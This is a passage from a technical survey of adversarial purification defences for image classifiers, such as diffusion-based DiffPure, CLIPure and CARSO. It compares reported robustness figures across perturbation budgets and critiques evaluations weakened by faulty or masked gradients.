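where α falls from 1 at t* = 0 to almost 0 at t* = 1. The diffusion model then runs its usual reverse process from t* back to 0, with fresh noise at each step, and the classifier labels the cleaned picture.

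Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between noisy clean pictures and noisy attacked ones can only fall as t* rises. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart, so this means that noise brings clean and attacked pictures together.

The theorem does not say how much noise a given perturbation requires, but this is easy to work out for a single picture. If the noise has standard deviation σ relative to the picture, the KL divergence between the noisy original and the noisy attacked version is

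‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

A perturbation twice as long therefore needs twice as much noise to be equally well hidden.

Against attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1, which corresponds to noise with a σ of about 0.17 under the usual schedule. The noise has a total L2 length of about 9.4, over five times the maximum perturbation length of 1.74, but it is spread over 3,072 dimensions. Along the direction of the perturbation, the noise is typically only about 0.17, a tenth of the perturbation's length. The perturbation is therefore still present in the noisy image, and the defence depends on the diffusion model removing it.

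More noise also destroys more of the image. In a second theorem, Nie and colleagues prove that the distance between the cleaned image and the original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is lowest at t* = 0, when the purifier does nothing, so the theorem describes only the harm that noise does.

As Nie and colleagues increased t* on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. Their main tests used t* = 0.075 against L2 perturbations of length 0.5 and t* = 0.1 against L∞ perturbations of 8/255, whose L2 length can be over three times as great. (One passage in the paper swaps these two t* values.) The best value was 0.15 against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

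With these settings, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% at 4/255 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Two tests went beyond the standard budgets. Against perturbations with an L2 norm of 1 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual budget, DiffPure scored 70.9%, compared with 47.8% for a network adversarially trained on L2 perturbations. On celebrity face photographs, where the classifier only had to detect glasses, it scored about 90% at 16/255.

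The faces needed a t* of 0.4 to 0.5, four to five times the CIFAR-10 value, yet accuracy on clean pictures was still 94%. A pair of glasses covers many pixels in a high-resolution photograph, so it can survive noise that would erase the object in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The largest perturbation that noise can hide without ruining the picture therefore depends on the task as well as the purifier. However, the attack on the faces did not use exact gradients, and attacks of that kind later proved far too weak against DiffPure.

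### Using more noise without losing the picture

One response to the trade-off is to choose the noise level separately for each picture. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best t* differs between pictures and that cleaner ones need less noise (*Sample-specific Noise Injection for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*). Such a purifier could in principle use more noise against larger perturbations. But an attacker who knows the rule for setting the noise level can look for perturbations that make the purifier use too little. Smoothing has the same problem when its noise varies from picture to picture.

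*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) instead uses far more noise for every picture and steers the reverse process back towards the input. At each step, the picture moves part of the way towards a target, which is the input plus a small random offset. The offset is meant to keep the result close enough to the input to show the same object, but not so close that it reproduces the perturbation. The pull towards the target weakens as the noise falls and stops at a chosen noise level.

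Nguyen and colleagues tried starting noise levels from 0.5 to 32 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was highest at 16, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. This kind of diffusion model normally uses a scale on which black and white are 2 apart, so noise of 16 leaves practically nothing of the picture. Information about what the picture shows has to come from the pull towards the input, which also carries the perturbation.

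Other tests of NADD support this reading. When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the pull at a noise level of 0.585 worked best against L∞ attacks, and stopping it earlier, at a higher noise level, lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Once the pull stops, the model cleans the picture by itself, much as DiffPure does from its starting noise level, about 0.34 on the same scale for CIFAR-10. NADD seems to have moved the trade-off from the starting noise to the stopping point.

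Nguyen and colleagues tested NADD only at standard budgets. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but 59.5% under 200-step PGD with gradients averaged over 20 random purifications. DiffPure scored 63.1% and 46.8% in the same comparison. On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD kept 44.2% under AutoAttack. The paper calls this a record among both adversarial training and purification methods, but the adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had already reached 56.1% in 2024. NADD's clearer advantage is speed. It takes 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for a purifier that repeats the process eight times.

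### Randomness and faulty gradients

DiffPure draws new random numbers each time it cleans an image, so an attacker has to design the perturbation on one set of draws and use it on another. The original results hinted that this randomness mattered. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

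A second problem was that exact gradients take too much memory to compute, because the reverse process makes many passes through a large network and every pass has to be stored. Nie and colleagues used a method that saves memory but introduces errors. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), attacked DiffPure with more accurate gradients and found 46.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

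*How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Liu and Wei, 2025) removed the first problem by fixing the random numbers and letting the attacker know them. Against an ordinary PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the diffusion purifier kept 71.9% accuracy with changing random numbers and 23.7% with fixed ones. On ImageNet at 4/255, with approximate gradients, the figures were 63.7% and 29.5%. Fixing the random numbers did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. When an attack was designed for one set of random numbers and tested on another, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose to 77.4%, so the mismatch between the two sets explains most of the apparent robustness.

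An attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so 23.7% is too pessimistic for a purifier that draws new ones each time. But the attacker can often submit the same picture repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) therefore cleaned each attacked picture ten times and scored the defence in two ways, by whether all ten answers were right and by whether the most common answer was right. They also corrected several errors in earlier gradient calculations, such as rounding that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

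The corrections alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 36.9% to 17.2%, under the rule that all ten answers must be right. The higher figure came from an earlier implementation with supposedly exact gradients. The next table collects results at 8/255 for DiffPure or close copies of it. The classifiers and test pictures differ somewhat between rows.

| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
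|---|---|
| AutoAttack, memory-saving gradients, one purification | 70.6% |
| PGD, more accurate gradients, one purification | 46.8% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients, most common of ten answers | 39.5% |
| PGD, random numbers fixed and known to the attacker | 23.7% |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients, all ten answers must be right | 17.2% |

The last figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If every picture had an independent 84% chance of a correct answer on each attempt, all ten answers would be right for only about 17% of pictures. The all-ten figure is appropriate when an attacker can retry freely and needs only one success. For a system that can run ten purifications per picture, the majority vote is fairer, but DiffPure still falls far below the 68% that the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models reached in tests by Scionis and colleagues. On ImageNet at 4/255, majority-vote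 accuracy was between 30% and 33%, depending on the classifier.

Kassis and colleagues also explain that the original argument for purification fails because it wrongly assumes that the diffusion model turns any noisy input into a natural picture of the right class. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with exploitable errors, and an attack with accurate gradients through the whole system can steer it towards a natural-looking picture of the wrong class.

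The purifier MimicDiffusion builds the cleaned image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, but perturbations can still affect the output through that guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but its evaluation left out the gradients that run through the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy under a majority vote fell to between 26% and 28%. NADD's pull towards the input gives perturbations a similar path, so an attack on NADD also needs correct gradients through that path.

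*DiffBreak* reports its most damaging result for perturbations limited by perceptual distance, with no limit on their norm. The maximum is an LPIPS distance of 0.05, which Kassis and colleagues took from earlier work as a threshold for changes that people do not notice. These perturbations change neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth alterations that noise hides poorly. Even with a majority vote, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

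These perturbations can be numerically large without changing the label, so they test the case for purification better than a larger L∞ budget, under which some labels may change. The test's weak point is its threshold, because Kassis and colleagues checked example pictures by eye but did not ask people to label them. They conclude that current diffusion purification is not a viable defence against adversarial perturbations. The evidence supports this conclusion for a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier, though the majority-vote scores show that such a purifier gives some protection within a norm budget.

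### Shrinking most perturbations and amplifying a few

The 23.7% accuracy that remains with fixed random numbers still needs an explanation, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no accuracy at 8/255. In their first test, Liu and Wei found that the purified picture was consistently farther from the original than the attacked one had been, mostly because the random numbers moved it. This rules out the obvious explanation that purification brings the attacked picture back towards the original.

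With the random numbers fixed, purification brought different perturbed versions of a picture close together. For random perturbations, the average L2 distance from their centre fell from about 1.0 to about 0.24. The classifier then receives a shifted picture with a smaller perturbation. Across different samplers and noise levels, purifiers that shrank random perturbations more also had higher robust accuracy.

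If an attacker's perturbation shrank by the same factor, 8/255 would act like 2/255 and 16/255 like 4/255. In tests by Sridhar and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 18.2% accuracy at 2/255 and 1.5% at 4/255. The first figure is not far from 23.7%, and the second suggests that little accuracy would remain at 16/255. This prediction is rough because an attacker does not choose directions at random. PGD's perturbations shrank to 80% of their length on images that were still classified correctly, but kept 99% of their length on images that were misclassified.

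More noise helped in these tests, up to a point. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 with fixed random numbers. The second row is for a purifier that runs the reverse process on the image without adding noise first.

| Starting time t* | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added first | 0.1% | 8.6% | 23.7% | 35.3% | 39.5% | 40.2% |
| Reverse process only | 0.6% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% | 46.5% | 42.6% |

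The best starting time was therefore two to three times the 0.1 that DiffPure uses. However, accuracy on clean pictures falls as t* rises, and Liu and Wei suspect that faulty gradients inflate the results at 0.3. The second row is harder to reconcile with the idea that added noise masks the perturbation, because skipping the noise improved the result at every starting time. When the attacker knows the random numbers, the protection must therefore come mainly from the reverse process. All these tests used standard budgets, so they do not show whether the best t* rises with the size of the attack.

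The reverse process shrinks perturbations in most directions but enlarges them in some. Liu and Wei measured how much it stretched or shrank small changes in different directions. Over 90% of the stretching factors were below 0.25, but 1.3% were above 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 40 directions in which the purifier makes a perturbation larger, and any one of them is enough for an attack if it leads to another class.

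*When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (ICML 2026) tracked clean and attacked images through the reverse diffusion process, using the same random numbers for both. The two moved apart during the early steps and partly came back together near the end. Perturbations inserted at an early step also tended to change the output more than those inserted later. The paper presents damping the early steps as a trade-off between preserving clean images and recovering attacked ones, not as a cure.

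This may be a further difficulty with large perturbations, because hiding them takes more noise and therefore a longer reverse process, with more steps in which the pictures can move apart. The pattern may not hold for every diffusion model, though. *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects* (2026) inserted perturbations while three diffusion models were generating pictures. In one model, the earliest perturbations always had the largest effect. In the other two, the most sensitive stage depended on how fine-grained the perturbation was, and finer perturbations had their largest effect later.

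### Purifying without randomness

If randomness makes purifiers look better than they are, one remedy is to remove it. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, describe a purifier that always gives the same output for the same input. It searches near the incoming picture for one that a diffusion-type model finds typical. To score a candidate x, it adds noise Ξ of strength σ, lets the model estimate that noise, and measures the error:

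R(x) = average over Ξ of ‖Ξ + σ·s(x + σΞ)‖².

Here s is the model's score function, which points in the direction where pictures become more probable, and −σ·s is the model's estimate of the noise. Hoang and colleagues show that for small σ, a low R favours peaks in the probability of natural pictures. Because an imperfect model can also create false low points in R, the search looks for an x where R stays low even if x moves slightly. The noise samples are fixed in advance, and the attacker is assumed to know them. The classifier is also trained on purified pictures.

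The purifier may move a picture by at most a chosen L2 distance. A larger distance removes more of the perturbation but costs accuracy on clean pictures, as these CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show:

| Largest move allowed | No attack | 20-step attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

The best score is nearly three times the 23.7% that Liu and Wei found with known random numbers. With 200 steps on 1,000 pictures, accuracy was 67.9% at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 63.9% at an L2 budget of 1. The L2 budget is twice the usual one, but the perturbations it allows are still shorter than the longest allowed at 8/255. Hoang and colleagues did not test larger L∞ budgets. At 16/255, a perturbation can have an L2 length of 3.48, so a purifier that can move a picture by at most 3 could not always undo it. Raising that limit would further reduce accuracy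 on clean pictures.

Even the result at 8/255 is uncertain, because the attack used approximate gradients. It ran the real purifier forwards but computed gradients as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. The same approximation greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness in tests by Kassis and colleagues. Under a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.3% with the approximate gradients and 39.5% with corrected ones. Making a purifier deterministic removes one source of error in the evaluation, but its gradients can still mislead an attack.

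### Purifying CLIP's embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies a picture's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and labels a picture by finding the class description whose embedding points in the most similar direction. CLIPure first shifts the picture's embedding towards that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." and then classifies it as usual. This takes only 14% longer than running CLIP alone.

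CLIPure's reported scores are far above those of other purifiers. On 1,000 images per dataset, it kept 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, while CLIP alone dropped to zero. The attack was the PGD part of AutoAttack, run for 100 steps with gradients taken through the purification. Both budgets are standard, and the main results include no larger ones.

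In a later retest, *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported 90.0% accuracy for CLIPure under AutoAttack at 8/255, but 83.0% under an attack that used approximate gradients and ran for only ten steps. Approximate gradients usually weaken an attack, so the exact gradients are probably a poor guide for attacking CLIPure, and a better attack might lower its accuracy much further.

The arithmetic of the method raises the same doubt. Each update moves the picture's embedding v within the plane that contains v and the phrase's embedding t. The result is therefore a mixture a·v + b·t, and a class with embedding w gets a score proportional to

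a·(v·w) + b·(t·w).

The second term favors some classes over others, and the image affects this preference only through the factor b. As long as a is positive, a perturbation that gives a wrong class a large enough lead in CLIP should still give it the highest score after purification. Purification of this form therefore seems unlikely to turn a model with no robustness at 8/255 into one with 91%.

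MANI-Pure adds more noise in the frequency bands where a picture has little content, because Huang and colleagues found that common attacks concentrate there. They report 92.2% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 68.9% at 4/255 on ImageNet, both with CLIP as the classifier. They tested only standard budgets, and their PGD attack had ten steps. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure lost only one point of accuracy under PGD, which suggests that the attack was too weak to separate good purifiers from bad ones. The smooth perturbations in *DiffBreak* would be a harder test, since MANI-Pure is designed to preserve the input's coarse, low-frequency structure.

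### Compression across attack sizes

The clearest measurements over a range of perturbation sizes come from a different kind of purifier. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues compress and decompress each image before classifying it, hoping that compression discards the perturbation. They mainly wanted to know whether this defense works better when the compression model is realistic, meaning that it fills in lost detail with plausible texture, such as invented leaves on a tree, so that its output resembles a natural photograph.

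The defense passes each image through CRDR, a neural compression model with adjustable realism, before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under PGD with exact gradients. The perturbations in the last two columns exceed the standard budget.

| Realism and attack length | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 400 steps | 46.1% | 19.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
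| High, 10 steps | 62.0% | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| High, 400 steps | 62.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Realism helps, but less as perturbations grow. At 4/255, the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy under the longer attack, compared with 17% for the other version. The gap is 17 points at 2/255 but only one point at 16/255, where neither version offers useful protection. Räber and colleagues describe realism as a source of inherent robustness and a serious obstacle for attackers, which fits the results at small budgets much better than those at large ones.

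The number of attack steps matters more as the perturbation budget grows. Going from 10 to 400 steps removes a fifth of the realistic version's remaining accuracy at 2/255, but nine tenths at 16/255. A short attack can therefore make a purifier's accuracy seem to decline gently with perturbation size when it actually falls steeply.

Such a curve can be misleading, as it was for Hyperprior, another compression model. Under 400-step PGD at 16/255, its accuracy seemed to stay at 77.8%, almost the same as on clean images. Räber and colleagues replaced its gradients with random numbers and got nearly the same result, so the gradients contained no useful information. When they attacked through a substitute network with usable gradients, accuracy fell to 0.02% at 8/255.

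Comparable curves for diffusion purifiers are scarce because the attacks require so much computation. Lee and Kim's improved version of DiffPure took over an hour to process 100 pictures on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Lee and Kim reported 42% accuracy for it on ImageNet at 4/255, while Räber and colleagues measured about 20% in a small test at 8/255. The two attacks differ, so the drop cannot be attributed to perturbation size alone, but nothing here suggests that diffusion purifiers avoid the decline seen with compression.

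## Does adding purification to a low-sensitivity classifier cover both?

Low-sensitivity classifiers handle small perturbations fairly well but fail on most large ones. Purifiers usually leave part of the perturbation in the image, and even a slight remainder can make an ordinary classifier fail. Combining a purifier with a low-sensitivity classifier seems natural because the purifier would shrink a large perturbation to a small remainder that the classifier would tolerate.

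Adding a purifier could greatly improve accuracy against large perturbations. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and it had 53% accuracy against perturbations of that size but 18% at 16/255. If a purifier halved every perturbation and changed nothing else, accuracy at 16/255 would rise to 53%.

### A model of the remainder

A simple model shows when the combination helps. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and all its distances are L2 lengths.

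Suppose the purifier P moves a clean picture x by at most r₀ and shrinks a perturbation δ of length d to at most kd. Then

‖P(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖P(x) − x‖ + ‖P(x + δ) − P(x)‖ ≤ r₀ + kd,

so the purified picture lies at most r₀ + kd from the clean one. Suppose also that the classifier gives the right label to every picture within a distance ρ of x. The pair is then right whenever r₀ + kd is at most ρ, which means that it tolerates perturbations up to a length of

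(ρ − r₀)/k.

With ρ = 0.8, r₀ = 0.3 and k = 0.25, adding the purifier increases the range from 0.8 to 2.0. But k has to hold for the worst perturbation an attacker can find. If an adaptive attack finds one that keeps 70% of its length after purification, k is 0.7 and the range falls to 0.71, which is smaller than without the purifier.

The pair beats the classifier alone when (ρ − r₀)/k is greater than ρ, or

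k < 1 − r₀/ρ.

In the example, k must be below 0.625. A more robust classifier allows a larger k. Doubling ρ to 1.6 raises the limit to 0.81, while halving it to 0.4 lowers the limit to 0.25. This is the best argument for pairing a purifier with a low-sensitivity classifier instead of an ordinary one.

In Liu and Wei's measurements of a diffusion purifier, k was about 0.25 for random perturbations but between 0.8 and 0.99 for PGD perturbations. The first result matches the hopeful case in the example, and the second is worse than the bad case. But the PGD attacks targeted an ordinary classifier, and k may differ for attacks on a low-sensitivity one.

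It could well be higher, because attacks on a low-sensitivity classifier change more of the visible content, which purifiers are supposed to preserve and so may not remove. The smooth perturbations that Kassis and colleagues used against DiffPure succeeded for a similar reason.

The model overstates the harm from the purifier's own shift, r₀, because it treats the shift as if an attacker had chosen its direction. Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers move images farther than the attack does, yet classifiers label most clean images correctly after purification. The formula therefore gives a guaranteed range, but the true range may be longer.

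A purifier that barely moves clean pictures cannot shrink all changes. Suppose two clean pictures of different classes lie 10 apart, and the purifier moves each by at most 0.3 and shrinks perturbations of length up to 2 to a quarter of their length. The purified pictures then lie at least 9.4 apart. On the straight line between the original pictures, the first and last 2 units each shrink to at most 0.5, so the middle 6 units must span at least 8.4 after purification. The purifier therefore enlarges changes there by a factor of at least 1.4 on average. A purifier that protects well up to some distance can make the classifier more sensitive beyond it.

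### Cleaning from the classifier's own activations

*Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) describes CARSO, which connects the classifier and purifier more closely than the model assumes. An adversarially trained classifier, a WideResNet-28-10, first processes the picture. The purifier then generates a clean-looking reconstruction from random numbers and the values that many of the classifier's layers computed, without receiving the picture itself. CARSO makes eight reconstructions with different random numbers, runs the same classifier on each, and combines the results.

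The purifier is the generating half of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The researchers chose it over a stronger diffusion model because an attacker can compute exact gradients through it, which should make the evaluation fairer. They train it on both clean and perturbed images, always with the clean image as the target, and leave the classifier unchanged.

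Training a purifier on large perturbations does not automatically protect against smaller ones. In early trials on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a purifier trained only on full-budget PGD attacks remained vulnerable to smaller perturbations. The final recipe therefore uses one-step and PGD attacks at both full and half budget. The early trials attacked only the classifier, so they do not measure robustness to attacks on the whole system.

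The table compares CARSO with its classifier alone under attacks with a budget of 8/255. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The classifier's results use the standard AutoAttack, while CARSO's use the version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 random draws.

| Dataset | Classifier alone, no attack | CARSO, no attack | Classifier alone, attacked | CARSO, attacked |
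|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 67.7% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.9% | 68.1% | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.2% | 56.3% | 31.3% | 53.6% |

If these figures are right, the combination raises accuracy under attack by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 20 on the other two datasets, but lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 5 to 9 points. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is also higher than the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues, a much larger model.

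There are strong reasons to doubt them. The attack costs CARSO 11 points on CIFAR-10 but only about one point on CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 is much harder and the classifier alone loses 35 points there. The likeliest explanation is the rule that combines the eight results. If lᵢₐ is the classifier's score for class i on reconstruction a, the combined probability of class i is

Pᵢ = (1/Z)·∏ₐ exp(exp(lᵢₐ)),

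where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers also tried two ordinary rules, averaging the scores and averaging the probabilities. Clean accuracy stayed the same to within 0.02 points, but accuracy under attack collapsed:

| Rule for combining the eight results | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Averaged scores | 0.9% | 4.4% |
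| Averaged probabilities | 0.9% | 4.4% |

The researchers take this as proof that their rule is central to CARSO's robustness. They argue, correctly, that it stops an attacker from overturning the result by lowering the correct class's score on a single reconstruction, since exp(l) can't fall below zero. But the rule makes it easier to overturn the result by raising a wrong class's score. The winning class is the one with the largest sum of exp(lᵢₐ) over the reconstructions. If the correct class scores 3.5 on all eight, its sum is about 265, and a wrong class that scores 6 on one of them beats it with 403 from that reconstruction alone. Dividing by Z, which the researchers expect to dampen this effect, can't change which class wins because Z is the same for every class.

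Gradient masking explains the result better. If a single reconstruction gives the correct class a score of 5 and the only other class a score of 3, the double exponential turns this difference of 2 into exp(5) − exp(3), or about 128. The usual loss then has a gradient of around 10⁻⁵⁶, which rounds to zero at normal computer precision. The same problem occurred with the CIFAR-10 model whose scores Croce and Hein had to scale down. AutoAttack's other loss is unaffected by multiplying all the scores by the same number, but a double exponential distorts them in a more complicated way.

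An attacker could avoid the problem by designing the perturbation against the version with averaged scores and then using it on CARSO. Both versions have the same classifier, purifier and reconstructions, and their rules for combining scores almost always agree on clean pictures. A perturbation that defeats one version should therefore usually defeat the other. The paper doesn't report this test, and until someone runs it, 76.1% should be treated as a loose upper bound on CARSO's robust accuracy.

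At 8/255, the classifier alone is 67.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, but adding the purifier with averaged scores reduces this to 0.9%. This is a real case of what happens in the model when k is too large. The attacker can apparently alter the classifier's internal values enough to make the purifier generate images that the classifier gets wrong.

Swapping the networks inside CARSO gives another odd result. When an ordinary network processes the input image and the adversarially trained one only labels the reconstructions, the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises to 79.8%. It should fall, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can greatly change what an ordinary network computes, which should give the purifier worse information. With ordinary networks in both places, the reported accuracy is still 70.7% under attack, compared with 73.1% without. Either the purifier learned to use the changes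 an attack causes to undo it, or the attack did not work properly. The collapse under averaging makes a faulty attack the more likely explanation.

### Adversarial training of the purifier

The purifier can also be the part that learns to resist attacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start from a purifier that someone has already trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Before it runs, a random transform damages the input, for example by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and blanking out a quarter of the picture in small patches. They then fine-tune the purifier to minimise

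L_original + λ·L_classifier, with λ = 0.1.

The first term is the purifier's original loss, which rewards realistic pictures close to the input. The second is the classifier's loss on the purified picture after an attack. The classifier is an ordinary one and does not change.

In terms of the model, the extra loss lowers k for changes that would mislead the classifier. The purifier must remove these changes but can leave harmless ones alone. Together, the purifier and classifier are less sensitive, even though the classifier on its own is as fragile as before.

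Lin and colleagues applied the method to two earlier purifiers. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier:

| Purifier and attack | Original purifier | With AToP |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 59.6% | 72.9% |
| GAN, CIFAR-10, L2 length 0.5 | 63.7% | 80.5% |
| GAN, CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38.9% | 43.6% |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.7% | 59.2% |
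| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10, L2 length 0.5 | 45.1% | 65.4% |

A GAN is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Each test used 512 pictures, so the figures are uncertain by several points, but most of the gains are much larger.

With an ordinary ResNet-18 and the noisy transform, the fine-tuning also raised accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 90.0%, because the classifier's loss guided which details the purifier restored. Without noise in the transform, the original purifier had 0% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, and AToP raised this to about 37% while leaving clean accuracy at 93.4%. So some of the protection comes from the adversarial training rather than the random damage.

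Lin and colleagues tested one perturbation size beyond the standard budget, an L2 length of 1. Under AutoAttack, AToP with a ResNet-50 kept 73.4% accuracy. The same type of network without a purifier kept 47.8% after adversarial training on L2 perturbations and 19.2% after training on L∞ perturbations. A separate test compared the original and fine-tuned purifiers at this length, using 20-step PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness:

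| Random transform | Original purifier | With AToP |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patches only | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Noise and blank patches | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Noise and patches, repeated until every pixel is new | 26.2% | 41.6% |

With noise and one set of blank patches, most of the accuracy was present before adversarial training, which added less than six points. The bottom row is a reason to doubt the other tests. At 8/255, the fine-tuned purifier with the repeated transform kept 72% accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients, even though that budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. The two budgets allow different kinds of perturbation, but such a large gap suggests the approximate gradients made the attack at 8/255 too weak.

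The method's results also need retesting with attacks suited to randomised defences. According to the CARSO paper, a later diffusion purifier from the same group scored 78.1% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with approximate gradients, but 66.4% when its creators repeated the test with a more suitable attack. Fine-tuning diffusion models is also slow. Lin and colleagues needed 144 minutes to generate 1,000 images and fine-tune on them, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN.

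One experiment tested the simplest form of this combination by replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy improved further, but accuracy on clean images fell.

### Combinations that rely on secrecy

Khalili, Bright and colleagues (*LightPure*, 2024) found the same trade-off with a purifier designed for phones, cars and drones. LightPure adds a little noise and removes it in a single pass through a GAN, which makes it about ten times faster than DiffPure. Feeding its output to an adversarially trained classifier gave slightly better robustness than either part alone and slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

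This test covered only an attacker who lacks full access to the system, and the gain was small even against that attacker. Khalili and colleagues consider this the most realistic case for a mobile device, because anyone who could read the device's internal values could probably attack it more directly. That is reasonable if the system's maker keeps the networks secret. But such an attacker can't search for the perturbations that the purifier shrinks least, so the test doesn't measure the worst-case k.

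In 2025, Li, Yin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, reported a far larger gain from a far simpler purifier. It is an autoencoder with only three small layers, which they train to reproduce clean CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fix it in place in front of the classifier and run adversarial training on the pair, so that both the attack and the learning pass through the autoencoder M:

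min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, M(x + δ), y) ].

Li and colleagues found that adding a purifying autoencoder to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 48.5% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.3%. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 19.2% to 33.7%. But they state that the defence requires the attacker not to know about the autoencoder, because attacking the classifier and autoencoder together would greatly weaken it.

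The system's accuracy was 82.2% under an attack that used its classifier. In the same paper, perturbations designed on a different network, an adversarially trained ResNet-34, reduced accuracy to 64.0%, even though they were made without any access to the system. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 64.0%.

In those transfer tests, the autoencoder made little difference. With standard adversarial training, it changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between -0.8 and +5.2 points, depending on the length of training and the network used to make the perturbations. The headline gain also appeared when the classifier was still highly sensitive to perturbations. Adding an autoencoder to a network trained by ordinary distillation, without adversarial images, raised its accuracy from 1.9% to 77.7%.

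There is little reason to expect the autoencoder to improve robustness against an attacker who knows about it. The autoencoder and classifier together form a network with three extra layers at the front, and adversarial training on that network should give roughly the usual robustness. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder at random from a large group and keeping others in reserve. This might delay an attacker, but it would not make any single autoencoder-classifier pair more robust.

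### Tests beyond the standard budget

None of these papers gives a result at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the size at which the combination would have most to prove.

| System | Combination with an adversarially trained classifier | Tests beyond the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| CARSO | In all main tests | Only a check at 0.95 |
| AToP | In one experiment | L2 length 1, with an ordinary classifier |
| LightPure | In one experiment | None |
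| Autoencoder in training | In most tests | None |

The CARSO paper tests its classifier at an L∞ budget of 0.95 to check for gradient masking, not to measure useful robustness, since no classifier can beat chance at that budget. Accuracy was below 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% or lower on the other datasets, as it should be, but this is weak evidence that the accuracy reported at 8/255 is reliable.

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) aim to stop a wider range of attacks, covering both norm-bounded perturbations and "unrestricted" adversarial images, which a generative model creates from scratch. Unrestricted images have no original and therefore no perturbation size, so this aim overlaps with protection against large perturbations but is not the same.

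Like the remainder model, the purifier shrinks the perturbation and restores the picture in separate stages. It first blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings, which weakens fine-grained perturbations. A diffusion model for sharpening pictures then restores the lost detail in 15 steps. The classifiers are ordinary ones, so the remaining perturbation has to be very small.

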